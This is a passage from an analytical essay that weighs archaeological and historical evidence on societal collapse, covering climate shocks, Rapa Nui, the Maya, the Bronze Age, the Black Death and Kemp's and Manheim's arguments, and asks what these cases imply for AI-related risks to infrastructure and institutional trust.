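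They suggest that recurrent droughts may have worn down Mughal India and medieval Japan, but say that exactly how this happened "still requires explanation". *Hydroclimatic instability accelerated the socio-political decline of the Tang Dynasty* gives a more detailed account of northern China between 800 and 907. Farmers there had been replacing millet with wheat and rice, which tolerate drought less well. Repeated floods and droughts then caused food shortages and cut supplies to the northern frontier, while rival powers stepped up their raids. The study presents climate as one of several causes. Here, too, a choice made before the worst shocks had left the state less able to withstand them.

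The Sasanian Empire, which ruled Persia from 224 to 651, is a good counterexample. In *The Climatic Resilience of the Sasanian Empire*, Jacobson, Gascoigne and Fleitmann (2025) compared its history with nine records of past rainfall and moisture from caves, lakes and a peat bog. One of the empire's two great periods of growth, from 498 to 622, included the driest phase in its history. Most of the records show conditions getting wetter as it declined. *Navigating polycrisis* had listed the empire's fall among crises that occurred in adverse climatic conditions.

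The same drought contributed to the decline of Himyar, a kingdom in southern Arabia. Jacobson and colleagues think the Sasanians fared better because of their water supply. The Sasanians had many qanats, underground channels that carry groundwater to dry plains and flow almost as well in dry years as in wet ones. Himyar depended on dams and terraces, which lose water to evaporation and need far more labour to maintain. A simpler possibility is that part of the Sasanian Empire escaped the worst of the drought. The one detailed record near Lower Mesopotamia, a key farming region, does not show the early drying seen elsewhere.

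The empire's last decades fit the erosion claim better if one counts political shocks instead of droughts. A Byzantine counter-offensive began in 622. In 628 the king's son seized power, killed his father and brothers, and died of plague within months. Eleven rulers took the throne by 632, and Arab armies then conquered what was left. These shocks came within a few years of each other, so the empire had almost no time to recover.

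Monuments in the deserts of southern Arabia provide further evidence of endurance. McCorriston, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *South Arabia’s prehistoric monument landscape shows social resilience to climate change*, studied 371 stone monuments that herders in Dhofar, Oman, built over 7,000 years. The oldest contain blocks that took at least seven adults to move, and large groups must have built them in one go. As the land dried, smaller groups built smaller monuments, and eventually people added to monuments piece by piece on repeated visits. McCorriston and colleagues interpret this as a flexible way for scattered people to keep up their social ties.

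That is plausible, but herding survived partly because people stopped holding large gatherings. The evidence has long gaps, including one of about 1,700 years between the main period of tomb building and the next common type of monument. The landscape also dried out over millennia, which is a different test from a series of sudden shocks.

Volcanic eruptions are closer to what the erosion claim requires, because they are sudden, they recur, and bad government doesn't cause them. Gao, Ludlow and colleagues, in *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*, used ice cores to date eruptions and found that they were systematically associated with the fall of Chinese dynasties over two thousand years. *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict* reports that eruptions reduced the Nile flood in Egypt between 305 and 30 BC,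 and were associated with the start of revolts and with more sales of family land.

These studies show that shocks can help topple rulers, but not that one shock makes the next more dangerous. Researchers could test whether it does by comparing eruptions that came soon after another eruption with eruptions that came after decades without one. If the erosion claim is right, the first group should have led to more revolts and fallen dynasties than eruptions of the same size in the second group.

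### How coincidence comes to look like cause

Most studies of climate and collapse have much less precise dates than this. Suppose droughts strike a region at random, about once a century. If an archaeologist can date a collapse only to within 50 years either way, the chance that at least one drought falls inside that 100-year window is 63 percent. With a five-year window, the chance is 5 percent. So if 60 percent of the collapses on a list coincide with a drought, that could be pure chance.

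Much of the Sasanian evidence is imprecisely dated. Many surveys of ancient settlements date a village only as "Sasanian", a span of over 400 years, and the dates of pollen samples are often uncertain by centuries. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that people could have abandoned some regions before, during or after the Arab conquest. Their case against a climatic cause is stronger than a case for one would be, because the dates of wars and reigns are well known and several independent records agree on the dry phase.

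Burke, Grove and colleagues (2025), in *The archaeology of climate change*, describe a similar problem in research on human evolution, where many studies treat matching dates as a sign of cause. Better dating can help correct this. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, used layers of volcanic ash from historically dated eruptions to build a timeline for a remote upland site in the north of Ireland. They found that people kept living on this marginal land throughout the climate swings of the last thousand years.

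Cases like that rarely become famous, which creates a bias. White, Collet and colleagues (2025), in *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, observe that historians usually begin with an exceptional climatic event or an exceptional outcome, so their cases may not be typical. Listing the shocks first and then following every society they hit would address this. But large statistical studies can mislead too, according to White and colleagues, because a simple correlation misses delayed or indirect effects. It would therefore miss the erosion of a society by repeated shocks.

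Radiocarbon counts have further problems as a stand-in for population, because they depend on what survives in the ground, where archaeologists dig and what they pay to have dated. McCorriston and colleagues call summed dates problematic even in large samples. But *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* found that the counts agree with an independent measure, the proportion of young people in cemeteries. Pollen can provide another check, since it shows where forest grew back after people abandoned their fields. The Paris Basin study found such regrowth between 2900 and 2500 BC.

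These checks make it reasonable to trust radiocarbon counts on large changes, such as the growth that followed the arrival of farming. Testing the erosion claim takes more precision, because we need to know whether a population recovered faster from one downturn than from another, and an error of a few decades could reverse the answer.

### What a test of the accumulative AI argument would measure

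The accumulative argument is about trust and infrastructure, and modern data on both are far better than anything archaeologists have. A researcher testing the argument would need a list of shocks, drawn up without looking at what followed, and a measure of recovery after each.

| | Infrastructure | Institutional trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | A cyberattack or failure above a set size | A scandal, a disputed election or a widely believed fake |
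| Damage | Customers without power or payments | Drop in the share of people who trust courts, officials or news |
| Recovery | Hours until service returns | Months until trust returns to its earlier level |
| Sign of erosion | Slower repair after several recent shocks of equal size | Slower or incomplete return after several recent shocks |
| Comparison | Similar networks with few recent shocks | Similar countries with few recent shocks |

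The argument also depends on damage spreading from one system to another. Researchers would have to check whether power companies restore service more slowly in places where trust in officials has recently dropped, or whether trust takes longer to recover after a blackout. If each system recovers at its usual speed regardless of the others, the damage is not spreading. To blame AI, researchers would also have to separate the shocks in which it played a part from the rest, and show that the AI-related shocks come more often or take longer to repair.

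Critical slowing down could serve as an early warning. *Early warnings for multi-stage transitions in dynamics on networks* notes that researchers have already used such signals to predict failures in electrical grids. Changes in trust are harder to predict. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* reports that adding human behaviour to models of the environment can mute the usual warnings, although social data often give better warnings than environmental data do. Twenty years of annual surveys give an autocorrelation with a margin of error of about ±0.4, which is too wide to detect most changes. Monthly surveys over the same period would reduce the margin to about ±0.13.

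Evidence about droughts and harvests is somewhat useful for the part of the argument about institutions. Qing granaries and Ottoman relief worked only as long as officials ran them honestly and people cooperated, and a government facing repeated cyberattacks also needs money, competence and public confidence. This suggests that a state's condition before a shock matters at least as much as the number of shocks it has already had.

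The evidence is much less informative about infrastructure, because a failed power station can overload neighbouring stations within seconds, whereas a failed harvest does not usually stop crops from growing in the next valley. Qanats do suggest that a system with a built-in reserve copes better than one without, but engineers can test that directly on power grids.

The finding that experience helps is also hard to apply to AI. Farmers who had lived through one drought knew something about the next, because droughts do not change in response to what farmers learn. But people who use AI for fraud or sabotage can study a defence and look for a way around it. Radiocarbon dates spanning 30,000 years cannot show whether societies learn faster than attackers do, but records of successive cyberattacks on the same hospitals, banks and power companies could.

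## Checking famous collapses against the archaeology

Most people's idea of collapse comes from three or four societies rather than the hundreds used in statistical tests. Rapa Nui (Easter Island) and the Maya are among the best known. MOROS includes neither, so studies based on it will not correct mistaken accounts of them, and each has to be checked individually before it is used as evidence.

A good first step is to split the popular account of a collapse into claims that could be true or false separately. The story that the people of Rapa Nui cut down their trees and their society collapsed contains at least three: the forest disappeared, the population crashed, and the first caused the second. Ancient pollen can confirm that the forest disappeared without showing anything about the population. It also helps to identify which claims an argument depends on. A writer who cites Rapa Nui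 to show that a civilization can destroy itself must show that the population crashed, that this happened before Europeans arrived, and that the cause was on the island.

### The case against collapse stories

Jared Diamond's *Collapse* explains the fall of several past societies largely by environmental damage and people's responses to it. In 2009 the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee published *Questioning Collapse*, in which specialists disputed his accounts society by society. In a 2010 open letter, *From the Editors of Questioning Collapse*, McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues say that Diamond and others persistently confuse profound social change with biological extinction. In the cases they studied, many people survived the end of a political order, and some flourished after it.

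Middleton, who reviewed seven famous cases in 2012, thinks that mass depopulation was not typical when ancient states collapsed. He suggests that readers expect it because biologists use "collapse" for population crashes and extinctions, and because European colonization emptied large parts of the Americas, Australia and the Pacific.

Abandoned places can mislead in a similar way. In 373 BC an earthquake and a tsunami struck the Greek city-state of Helike, which then ceased to exist as a political unit. Its neighbours divided the land, and the survivors joined other communities, where archaeologists can no longer tell them apart from anyone else. Middleton (2018), in a review of *Social Theory in Archaeology and Ancient History*, describes a larger example from southern India. People moved to the imperial capital of Vijayanagara while its dynasty was successful and left as the dynasty failed.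 Enemies who sacked the city destroyed buildings associated with the rulers but spared other areas. Much of the infrastructure survived, but nobody moved back.

Middleton also connects explanations of collapse with the worries of the people who propose them. Stories about deforestation and overpopulation spread with the environmental movement from the 1960s, and climate explanations returned with concern about global warming. One of his examples is the Akkadian empire. Excavators at Tell Leilan, in northern Mesopotamia, argued that a drought beginning around 2200 BC emptied the region's cities and brought down the empire. Later work found that people stayed in most of the major cities and that urban life declined at different times in different places. Middleton favours the political explanation that the cities had usually been independent and their people wanted independence again.

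A theory inspired by present fears can still be true, so this is a reason to check a case carefully rather than dismiss it. The warning applies equally to anyone who searches history for societies that fell because of distrust or unemployed graduates.

The most political argument in *Questioning Collapse* is that stories of self-destruction hide conquest. A review on an anthropology blog, Savage Minds' *Questioning Collapse* (2010), quotes two contributors, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who call what happened on Rapa Nui genocide, not ecocide. Another contributor, Michael Wilcox, argues that stories of vanished peoples help conquest continue by obscuring their living descendants. A harmful story may still be true, but its harm is a good reason to check whether it leaves out a conqueror. Descendants do not always prefer the hopeful version, either. According to Middleton, Pueblo historians in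 the American Southwest tell of settlements that failed or went wrong.

### Diamond's reply

Diamond reviewed *Questioning Collapse* for *Nature* in February 2010 without telling readers that it was a critique of his own work. He wrote that it made no sense to call a society resilient if most of its people vanish, or if it loses writing, state government and great art for centuries. Even where survivors eventually rebuild, he argued, "the initial decline is sufficiently important to warrant being honestly called a collapse". He also complained that his critics had no alternative explanation.

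Diamond is right about the definition, since a loss of complexity that lasts for centuries is a collapse even if the people's descendants are alive today. Middleton similarly thinks that *Questioning Collapse* at least appears to suggest that collapse almost never happens, when political collapse recurs throughout history. But Diamond is wrong that his critics offer no explanation, because several of them blame colonialism. Savage Minds points out that he even accuses them of being uncomfortable with the fact of European conquest, which is one of the main subjects of *Questioning Collapse*.

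The narrower disputes are more useful to someone checking a case, because evidence can settle them. Diamond holds that the people of Chaco Canyon, in New Mexico, cut down its forest. McAnany and colleagues answer that the canyon had only scattered piñon and juniper trees and that builders always brought in their timber, from farther and farther away as nearby forests ran out. They correct Diamond about the canyon itself but concede that the Chacoans were using up the forests around it.

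### Rapa Nui

In the popular version, the population of Rapa Nui grew to about 15,000. The islanders felled their palm forest to make farmland and to move giant statues, the moai. Soil washed away, and without wood for canoes people could neither fish far offshore nor leave. Famine, war and cannibalism followed in the 1600s, and Europeans, who first arrived in 1722, found only 1,500 to 3,000 survivors. Diamond, in a passage quoted by Discover, wonders what the man who cut down the last palm tree said as he did it. Paul Bahn and John Flenley used the island in 1992 as an analogy for the whole Earth.

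The deforestation is the best-supported part of the story. Researchers generally agree that people transformed the island's environment, though rats probably also kept the forest from growing back, and one review has questioned how much forest there was to begin with.

The crash is much harder to support, because nobody counted the people before 1722. Middleton cites estimates of the peak population that run from 6,000 to 30,000. Depending on the estimates used, the population had halved by the time Europeans arrived, from 6,000 to 3,000, or fallen by 95 percent, from 30,000 to 1,500. If the island never held many more than 3,000 people, there was no crash. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) dispute the high estimates by examining the rock gardens in which islanders grew food. If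 there were never enough gardens to feed 15,000 people, the population could not have fallen from that level. Hunt and Lipo, who are among the co-authors, were already part of the dispute.

Other signs of a breakdown are missing or come too late. Archaeologists have found no firm evidence of cannibalism. The Dutch expedition of 1722 and a Spanish one in 1770 reported no toppled moai. James Cook saw fallen ones in 1774, and by the 1860s none were standing. Some statues may have fallen earlier, but the widespread toppling seems to have happened after Europeans arrived.

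Researchers have also tried to reconstruct the population from radiocarbon dates, and they disagree about what the dates show. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, used 244 dates from 95 sites and found three declines: one between 1450 and 1550, one between 1722 and 1774, and one in the nineteenth century. They explained them with a standard model of population growth:

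N(t) = N(t−1) × exp(r(1 − N(t−1)/K))

N is the population, r is its maximum growth rate and K is the number of people the island can feed. Each step from t−1 to t is 30 years. A population of 3,000 is stable if K is also 3,000. If K drops to 2,000 and r is 0.5, the population falls to about 2,300 in one step. Lima and colleagues let K vary with palm cover, with climate or with both, and concluded that long-term changes in climate had reduced the food available per person. So even their case for an early decline differs from the popular story, in which the islanders ruined themselves by cutting down trees.

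Their evidence for the declines is also thin. They defend their sample size by showing that it is dense for such a small island, but chance variation depends on the number of dates, not their density. The sample averages about eight dates per 30-year step, few enough for chance alone to move the count by a third. They also smoothed the curve over 100 years, which makes a decline from 1722 to 1774 hard to see. For climate, they used a reconstructed index of Pacific weather. In modern records, the index accounts for only about 12 percent of the year-to-year variation in the island's rainfall.

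*Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* compares the real radiocarbon curve with curves from populations simulated under four hypotheses about the effects of forest cover and climate. The researchers found that sampling error and the calibration of the dates could produce all the apparent ups and downs. None of the fitted models had a crash before European contact. But there were too few dates to tell the four hypotheses apart, so the result mainly shows that the radiocarbon record provides no good evidence of a crash, and is weaker evidence that there was none.

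DNA provides a more independent test. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains had reached a French museum by 1935 (*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, 2024). The islanders were probably born after the supposed crash of the 1600s but before slave raids and epidemics devastated the island in the 1860s.

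A population crash leaves a trace in DNA because later generations descend from a small number of survivors. Two people who share an ancestor may inherit an identical stretch of DNA. These stretches get shorter with each generation, averaging about 50/n centimorgans (a unit of distance along a chromosome) if the ancestor lived n generations ago. For people born around 1800, with 29 years to a generation, a crash in 1650 was about five generations back and would have left many shared stretches of around 10 centimorgans. The island's settlement, around 1250, was about nineteen generations back, so its small founding group would have left stretches of under 3 centimorgans.

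Moreno-Mayar and colleagues used a related signal, the way genetic variants along a chromosome occur together, to estimate how the population had changed over time. They then simulated some histories in which a second crash left 10 or 50 percent of the population, and others with no second crash. After comparing the simulations with the real genomes, they rejected a severe crash in the 1600s.

The genome study is the strongest evidence so far against the popular version, but it doesn't prove that the population never shrank. It estimates effective population size, which is the number of people who would account for the genetic pattern if everyone had an equal chance of leaving descendants, not the number actually alive. A small or brief decline would be hard to detect with 15 genomes. Lima and colleagues also place their decline between 1450 and 1550, earlier than the crash the genome study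 tested for.

The one population crash on Rapa Nui that everyone accepts had outside causes. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and smallpox followed. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues report that only about 110 people were left. Rapa Nui therefore gives little support to the claim that an isolated society will destroy itself. The island is good evidence that a small society can survive the loss of its forest and then nearly die out after meeting a more powerful one.

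### The Classic Maya

In the usual story of the Maya, drought destroyed their civilization and jungle overgrew their cities. The scholar Richardson Gill argued for a stark version, in which millions died because "the food and water ran out".

The political collapse is well established. During the Terminal Classic period, between about 750 and 1050, royal courts in the southern Maya lowlands ended one after another, and rule by divine kings never returned. Large areas lost most of their people. Diamond's figure of over 90 percent for lowland Guatemala may be too precise, but the loss was clearly severe, and "transition" is too mild a word for it.

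The collapse affected only some of the Maya. Middleton lists places that stayed occupied, such as Lamanai in Belize, and others that gained people and kept building and trading. The cities of northern Yucatán were thriving while those in the south failed. The northern cities collapsed later, and a new state then arose at Mayapán. The Spanish did not conquer the last Maya kingdom until 1697, and millions of Maya are alive today.

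The geography fits the drought theory poorly. Much of the evidence for drought comes from lakes in northern Yucatán, but the earliest collapses were in the south, which is wetter. In the southern region of Petexbatún, trouble began in the late seventh century, before the main droughts, and wars between rival cities weakened the region for more than a hundred years. Researchers there found no local sign of drought or famine.

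The timing is also less convincing than it looks. One set of lake cores puts the dry phases at 770 to 870 and 920 to 1100. These cover 230 of the 300 years of the Terminal Classic, so a date picked at random from the period has a 77 percent chance of falling in a dry phase. Gill and colleagues date four waves of abandonment to 760, 810, 860 and 910. Only two fall in these dry phases, fewer than the three or so expected by chance. Moving all four dates ten years later would make them all fit, and researchers can rarely date a drought that closely from lake mud. Gill's team matches the waves to other climate records, which may be better, but anyone who can choose among several records will probably find one that agrees.

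Drought may still have contributed in some places, as many specialists suspect. In 2025, White and colleagues still listed the Classic Maya among the societies for which scholars dispute the links between climate and conflict.

It is also unclear how many people died and how many left. McAnany and colleagues explored this with a computer model of Maya cities, which Middleton describes in his 2018 review. They varied land, weather and war, and added a "collapse button" that removed the royal family from a city. In the model, courts attracted people even during war or bad weather. When a court disappeared, its people tended to move to a surviving one instead of rebuilding where they were.

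If real people behaved this way, the emptying of a city was partly a result of political collapse and not its cause. A simulation can show only that this is possible. Archaeologists could test it by looking for southerners in northern cemeteries, because tooth chemistry preserves some evidence of where a person grew up. If they found few migrants anywhere, deaths and falling birth rates would have to account for more of the population loss.

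### The Late Bronze Age

Around 1200 BC, kings from Greece to Mesopotamia exchanged letters, gifts and metals. Within a few decades much of that world was gone, though the states of the region had very different fates. Popular accounts blame seaborne raiders, drought or earthquakes, and often describe a collapse of civilization itself despite these differences.

| State or region | What ended | What carried on |
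|---|---|---|
| Mycenaean Greece | Palaces, their rulers and writing | Villages, some towns, pottery styles and the Greek language |
| Hittite empire (Anatolia) | The empire and its capital | Smaller kingdoms in the southeast and in Syria, including one under a branch of the royal family |
| Ugarit (Syrian coast) | The city and its kingdom | Settlement elsewhere on the coast |
| Egypt | Control of Canaan and, about a century later, political unity | The monarchy, writing and temples |
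| Assyria | Much of its territory, for a time | The state, which later built a larger empire |
| Phoenician cities | Some of their old trading partners | City life and seaborne trade, which later expanded |

Greece is the hardest case for the resilience view. The palaces burned or fell out of use, monumental building stopped, and Greeks did not write again until they adopted an alphabet some four centuries later. This is close to Diamond's description of a society that loses writing, state government and great art for centuries. Middleton warns that people of the time may have left remains that are harder to find, especially in Messenia in the southwest. If so, the estimates of population loss that Tainter cites are too high. But few archaeologists would deny that many places emptied.

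Even so, the loss was uneven. Mycenaean culture lasted for about 150 more years without palaces. At Tiryns people rebuilt on the old palace site, at Mycenae someone still planned the town's layout, and parts of the northwest Peloponnese that had never had palaces were well populated. Only palace administrators had used the old script, so its disappearance made less difference to a farmer than the loss of writing would today.

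Tree rings record a severe drought in Anatolia from 1198 to 1196 BC, about when the Hittite empire was failing. White and colleagues report that researchers think the drought helped to destabilize the empire, and that the cooler, drier centuries that followed made recovery harder. They also warn that the dates of the climate shifts don't match the dates when particular towns were destroyed well enough to link the two. Most theories of collapse have weaker evidence than three precisely dated years of drought, but the drought can't explain why Egypt and Assyria survived the same troubled period.

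The earthquake theory has a similar weakness. The geophysicist Amos Nur proposed that a series of linked earthquakes over several decades wrecked many of the towns. But people had rebuilt Mycenaean palaces after earlier earthquakes damaged them. In AD 365 an earthquake reportedly destroyed more than a hundred towns on Crete and sent a tsunami into Alexandria, and the Roman state survived. Elizabeth French, who excavated at Mycenae, suggests that an earthquake there was the last of several disasters for an administration that had already overreached. That would support the erosion claim, but it is an interpretation of a single site.

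Of the three cases, the Late Bronze Age best supports the claim that societies are fragile. Several states ended within a few decades, and in Greece the loss of complexity lasted for centuries. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a connected world falls all at once, because some of the best-connected members survived.

### When resilience explains too much

Critics of collapse stories make a claim of their own that is hard to test. The bookseller NHBS's description of *Questioning Collapse* calls resilience "the leitmotif of the human story". Resilience could describe a population that holds steady through a drought, one that adapts by having half its people move away, or one that keeps its language after nine tenths die. Only extinction would refute the claim, and human populations very rarely disappear completely.

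Middleton pointed out in 2012 that writers sometimes use "adaptation" to explain why a society did not collapse and sometimes to describe the collapse itself. In resilience theory, which archaeologists borrowed from ecology, a system passes through growth, conservation, release and reorganization. He doubts that renaming a collapse "release" and a dark age "reorganization" teaches us much. He also observes that when a people survives but its culture changes profoundly, writers can call the result collapse or resilience, depending on whether they are interested in the culture or the people.

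Archaeologists who study Mediterranean landscapes have recently made more detailed criticisms. Scholars often write that something "increased" a society's resilience without specifying a scale or what the society was resilient to. Much of their evidence is broken pottery that survey teams collect from the surface of fields. This pottery often dates a farm only to within a century or more, which is too coarse to separate one phase of the cycle from the next. Erosion or later ploughing can also make an occupied valley look empty, which is an equally serious problem for accounts of collapse.

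Another criticism is that calling a society resilient can hide who suffered. A kingdom may survive a run of bad harvests by taking more grain and labour from its peasants. Someone who measures only whether the kingdom lasted will call it resilient, even though many of its people went hungry. Talk of systems and shocks can also leave out the decisions that made some people more vulnerable than others.

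Resilience is still a usable concept if researchers say in advance what has to survive, what shock it faces, and how much loss over how long would count as failure. Riris and colleagues did part of this when they scored how far each population recovered from a downturn. Their formula has flaws, but a population could get a low score. People who answer warnings about AI by saying that societies are resilient need to be equally specific about what they expect to survive.

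### Questions to ask of any case

Five questions will expose most of the problems described above. The Norse settlements in Greenland, another of Diamond's examples, show how to use them.

| Question | What to look for | Greenland Norse |
|---|---|---|
| What ended? | A dynasty, a state, a settlement, a culture or a people | Two farming settlements; the Inuit stayed in Greenland, and Norse society continued elsewhere |
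| For whom? | Separate evidence on rulers, townspeople, farmers and neighbours | Everyone in the settlements |
| How fast? | The gap between the first and last signs of failure | The western settlement ended in the late fourteenth century, the eastern about a hundred years later |
| How many died? | Graves, signs of hunger or violence, and migrants elsewhere | Unknown |
| How well is it dated? | The margin of error for the ending and for its supposed cause | Only roughly; a slight cooling began between 1250 and 1300, long before either settlement ended |

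Steel and colleagues recommend deciding what is harmful about a collapse before generalizing from past examples, which makes it especially important to ask who was harmed and how many died. For Greenland, scholars dispute both points. Diamond says that the Norse died out. McAnany and colleagues reply that Niels Lynnerup, who studied the skeletons, found no evidence of starvation. Middleton thinks it likely that people gradually moved back to other Norse lands as farming became harder. He reports possible evidence of deaths at only one abandoned farm, and archaeologists found no bodies there.

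Greenland can therefore support the claim that a small, remote community may end for good, but not the claim that such endings kill most of the people involved. It is also an odd example of a society that failed quickly, because the Norse lived there for almost 500 years. The historian J. R. McNeill points out in *Questioning Collapse* that none of the modern societies Diamond counts as successes has lasted that long.

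## Judging whether the past applies to a global society that uses AI

The irreversibility claim holds that collapse is permanent or global. Some past collapses permanently ended a region's institutions, but none was global. The Norse settlements in Greenland ended for good, but Norse people elsewhere carried on. In most famous collapses, some neighbours also survived, as Egypt and Assyria did when the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell.

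Recovery often depended on people outside the disaster. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima in 1945, and the city regained its earlier population within a decade, according to A Happier World, a video channel that has summarized the philosopher William MacAskill's work on collapse. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan. A global collapse would leave no outsiders to help, so both the reassuring and the frightening lessons of history need checking before anyone applies them to AI.

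### The Black Death

The Black Death is the best-known case of very high mortality without lasting collapse. Estimates of the death toll vary widely. A Happier World says the plague killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and about a tenth of humanity. Luisa Rodriguez, in a draft on recovery from collapse posted in 2022, gives 23 to 60 percent for Europe. Morris (2017), in *Plagues and Socioeconomic Collapse*, estimates that between a third and a half of the people in China, the Middle East and Europe had died by 1377. If those regions held about half of the world's population, a sixth to a quarter of humanity died, well above the tenth given by A Happier World. Part of the gap may come from China, where historians disagree about how many people the plague killed.

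Europe's population took about two centuries to recover from the plague. If half the population died, that recovery required average growth of only 0.35 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, roughly the world's growth rate in the 1960s, it would have taken 35 years. Europe recovered more slowly partly because the plague kept returning.

Kingdoms nonetheless kept collecting taxes and fighting wars, and A Happier World reports little harm to Europe's technological and economic development. This was not a collapse by Tainter's definition, though it might be by Jared Diamond's, which a drastic and lasting fall in population can satisfy. Many survivors became richer. If half the people die and the land and tools remain, each survivor has twice as much land and tools on average. Rodriguez describes a school of historians who think the high wages that followed gave people a reason to invent labour-saving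 machines, and so helped bring about the industrial revolution.

The Black Death killed people but left their fields, mills and ploughs intact. Most Europeans farmed, so a survivor could take over a dead neighbour's land. A large cyberattack would do roughly the opposite, disabling equipment but leaving alive the people who depend on it. The plague is therefore good evidence that institutions can survive the loss of a third or more of the population, but poor evidence about what happens when a society loses its power supply.

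### Kemp's case that collapse has become more dangerous

Luke Kemp, who compiled MOROS, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that past collapses often helped ordinary people but that a modern one would be far worse. He calls states "Goliaths" because they are large, violent and easier to topple than they look. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, explains that he thinks Goliaths arise where rulers can easily seize wealth such as grain, a few people can monopolize weapons, and the land is hard to leave. Elites then compete for status and take more from everyone else. Eventually they care so much about keeping power that they mishandle a rebellion or a drought.

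One of his examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Turkey founded about 9,000 years ago. For a thousand years its houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food. Then house sizes diverged. Economists estimate that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, doubled within three centuries. People abandoned the site a few centuries later.

Kemp finds signs of rising inequality before almost every collapse. Like lists of crises that followed high political stress, this finding needs a comparison with societies that did not collapse. Signs of inequality such as rich graves and great monuments also appear in states that survived long afterward. Egyptians, for example, built the Great Pyramid nearly four centuries before the Old Kingdom ended.

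Kemp's evidence that collapse helped ordinary people comes largely from skeletons, because so few of those people left any other record. Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), notes that 99.99 percent of the people of these millennia are missing from the historical record, as Kemp knows. Bones can show hard work and poor diet. Publishers Weekly's review, also titled *Goliath’s Curse*, cites his example of early farming women whose knees and toes were deformed by hours of grinding grain. People in the lands Rome conquered had been getting taller before the conquest, but the gains stalled as the empire grew. By the end of the western empire, people were 8 centimetres shorter than they would have been if the earlier trend had continued. Heights around the Mediterranean began to rise again after Rome's decline.

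The 8 centimetres is a gap between real people and a projection, so it is weaker evidence than a measured fall of that size would be. Taller skeletons also show only how the survivors and their descendants lived. If a collapse halves the population, the survivors have more land and eat better, and comparing averages from before and after leaves out everyone who died in between. Kemp is right that the Black Death reduced inequality, but most people would not want to live through it.

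He also cites Somalia, where the government fell in 1991. According to figures he recalled for Wismayer, over the next decade maternal mortality dropped by 30 percent, overall mortality by 24 percent and extreme poverty by 20 percent. These comparisons have a similar problem, because a famine killed a great many Somalis early in the decade. Somalia also received foreign aid and money from Somalis abroad, neither of which would arrive after a global collapse.

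Kemp agrees that a modern collapse would be different. He describes modern society as climbing a "rungless ladder", where the higher it climbs, the further it falls, and he worries about nuclear weapons, pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. In *Remember David*, a largely admiring review, Smaje (2026) summarizes Kemp's argument as being that individual societies now collapse less often than they used to, while the risk of one general collapse is growing.

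Kemp treats the past as a good guide to the causes of collapse but a bad guide to its consequences. There is a case for this, since peasants could still grow their own food after their king fell, while people in cities today depend on supermarkets. But modern societies differ in their causes of collapse too. Kemp credits unions and public health campaigns with much of the redistribution of the past two centuries. If he is right, people today have ways of reducing inequality that the inhabitants of Çatalhöyük may have lacked, and the same rise in inequality might be less dangerous now.

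His two fears about AI are hard to combine. One is that AI could help cause a global catastrophe. He complains that its developers muse about human extinction while lobbying against regulation. The other is a "Silicon Goliath", a future in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom. Such a regime would be dangerous because it would last, but his book argues that oppressive hierarchies are fragile. This second fear and the book's argument can both be true only if AI removes some weakness of earlier rulers, such as their need for soldiers and tax collectors who might change sides.

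Smaje objects to Kemp's theory of the state. He doubts that easily taxed cereals explain where states arose, because states can tax land or people without assessing the harvest. More importantly, he thinks Kemp explains politics almost entirely by rational calculation, treating rulers as bandits and subjects as people who escape when they can. If many subjects also believed in their rulers, unequal states may have been sturdier than Kemp's theory implies.

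If Kemp is right that a modern collapse would be global, no past case shows what would follow it. A critic at Scoop, a New Zealand news site, goes further and rejects drawing any lessons about humanity's future from the past. That is too sweeping, and it would rule out reassurance as well as alarm.

### The fragile world hypothesis

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) gives a different reason to think that danger is growing. Useful technologies come to depend on each other, and Manheim proposes that if this continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Nick Bostrom had suggested that humanity might one day invent a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, but Manheim argues that collapse doesn't require such an invention.

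His simplest model is a system that needs all of its parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, while a modern one may need satellite positioning, computer chips, remote servers and their suppliers. Suppose each input has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year.

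| Farm | Chance that it stops in a year |
|---|---|
| 3 inputs, no backups | 3% |
| 100 inputs, no backups | 63% |
| 100 inputs, each with an independent backup | 1% |
| 100 inputs with backups, where a tenth of failures disable the backup too | 10% |

In this example, a complex farm with good backups is safer than a simple one without any. Complexity becomes dangerous when backups are missing or fail for the same reason as the thing they replace.

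Manheim's examples show how easily a shared weakness can go unnoticed. Carmakers had spread their orders for metallic paint among several suppliers, but all the suppliers bought pigment from one factory, which the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down. A study of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12 to 13 percent of their direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain. The Spectre security flaws affected processors of different designs because they all used the same technique to run faster.

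He also explains why firms will not fix this on their own. A failing company can lose no more than its own value, even if it ruins its customers, so it spends less on safety than would be best for everyone. Moderate spending may even make matters worse, because it prevents small failures that would have served as warnings, and engineers keep adding to the system until it has a much larger failure.

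Manheim says his hypothesis fails if new technology in every critical area favours robustness over efficiency, if resources become so abundant that backups cost almost nothing, or if engineers learn to spot hidden weaknesses in advance. AI could help with the last of these if people repaired the faults it found. He adds that a complete collapse also requires that failures spread or share a cause, and that people be unable to go back to simpler systems. He defends that last condition by pointing out that farms discard old equipment and lose old techniques when workers leave.

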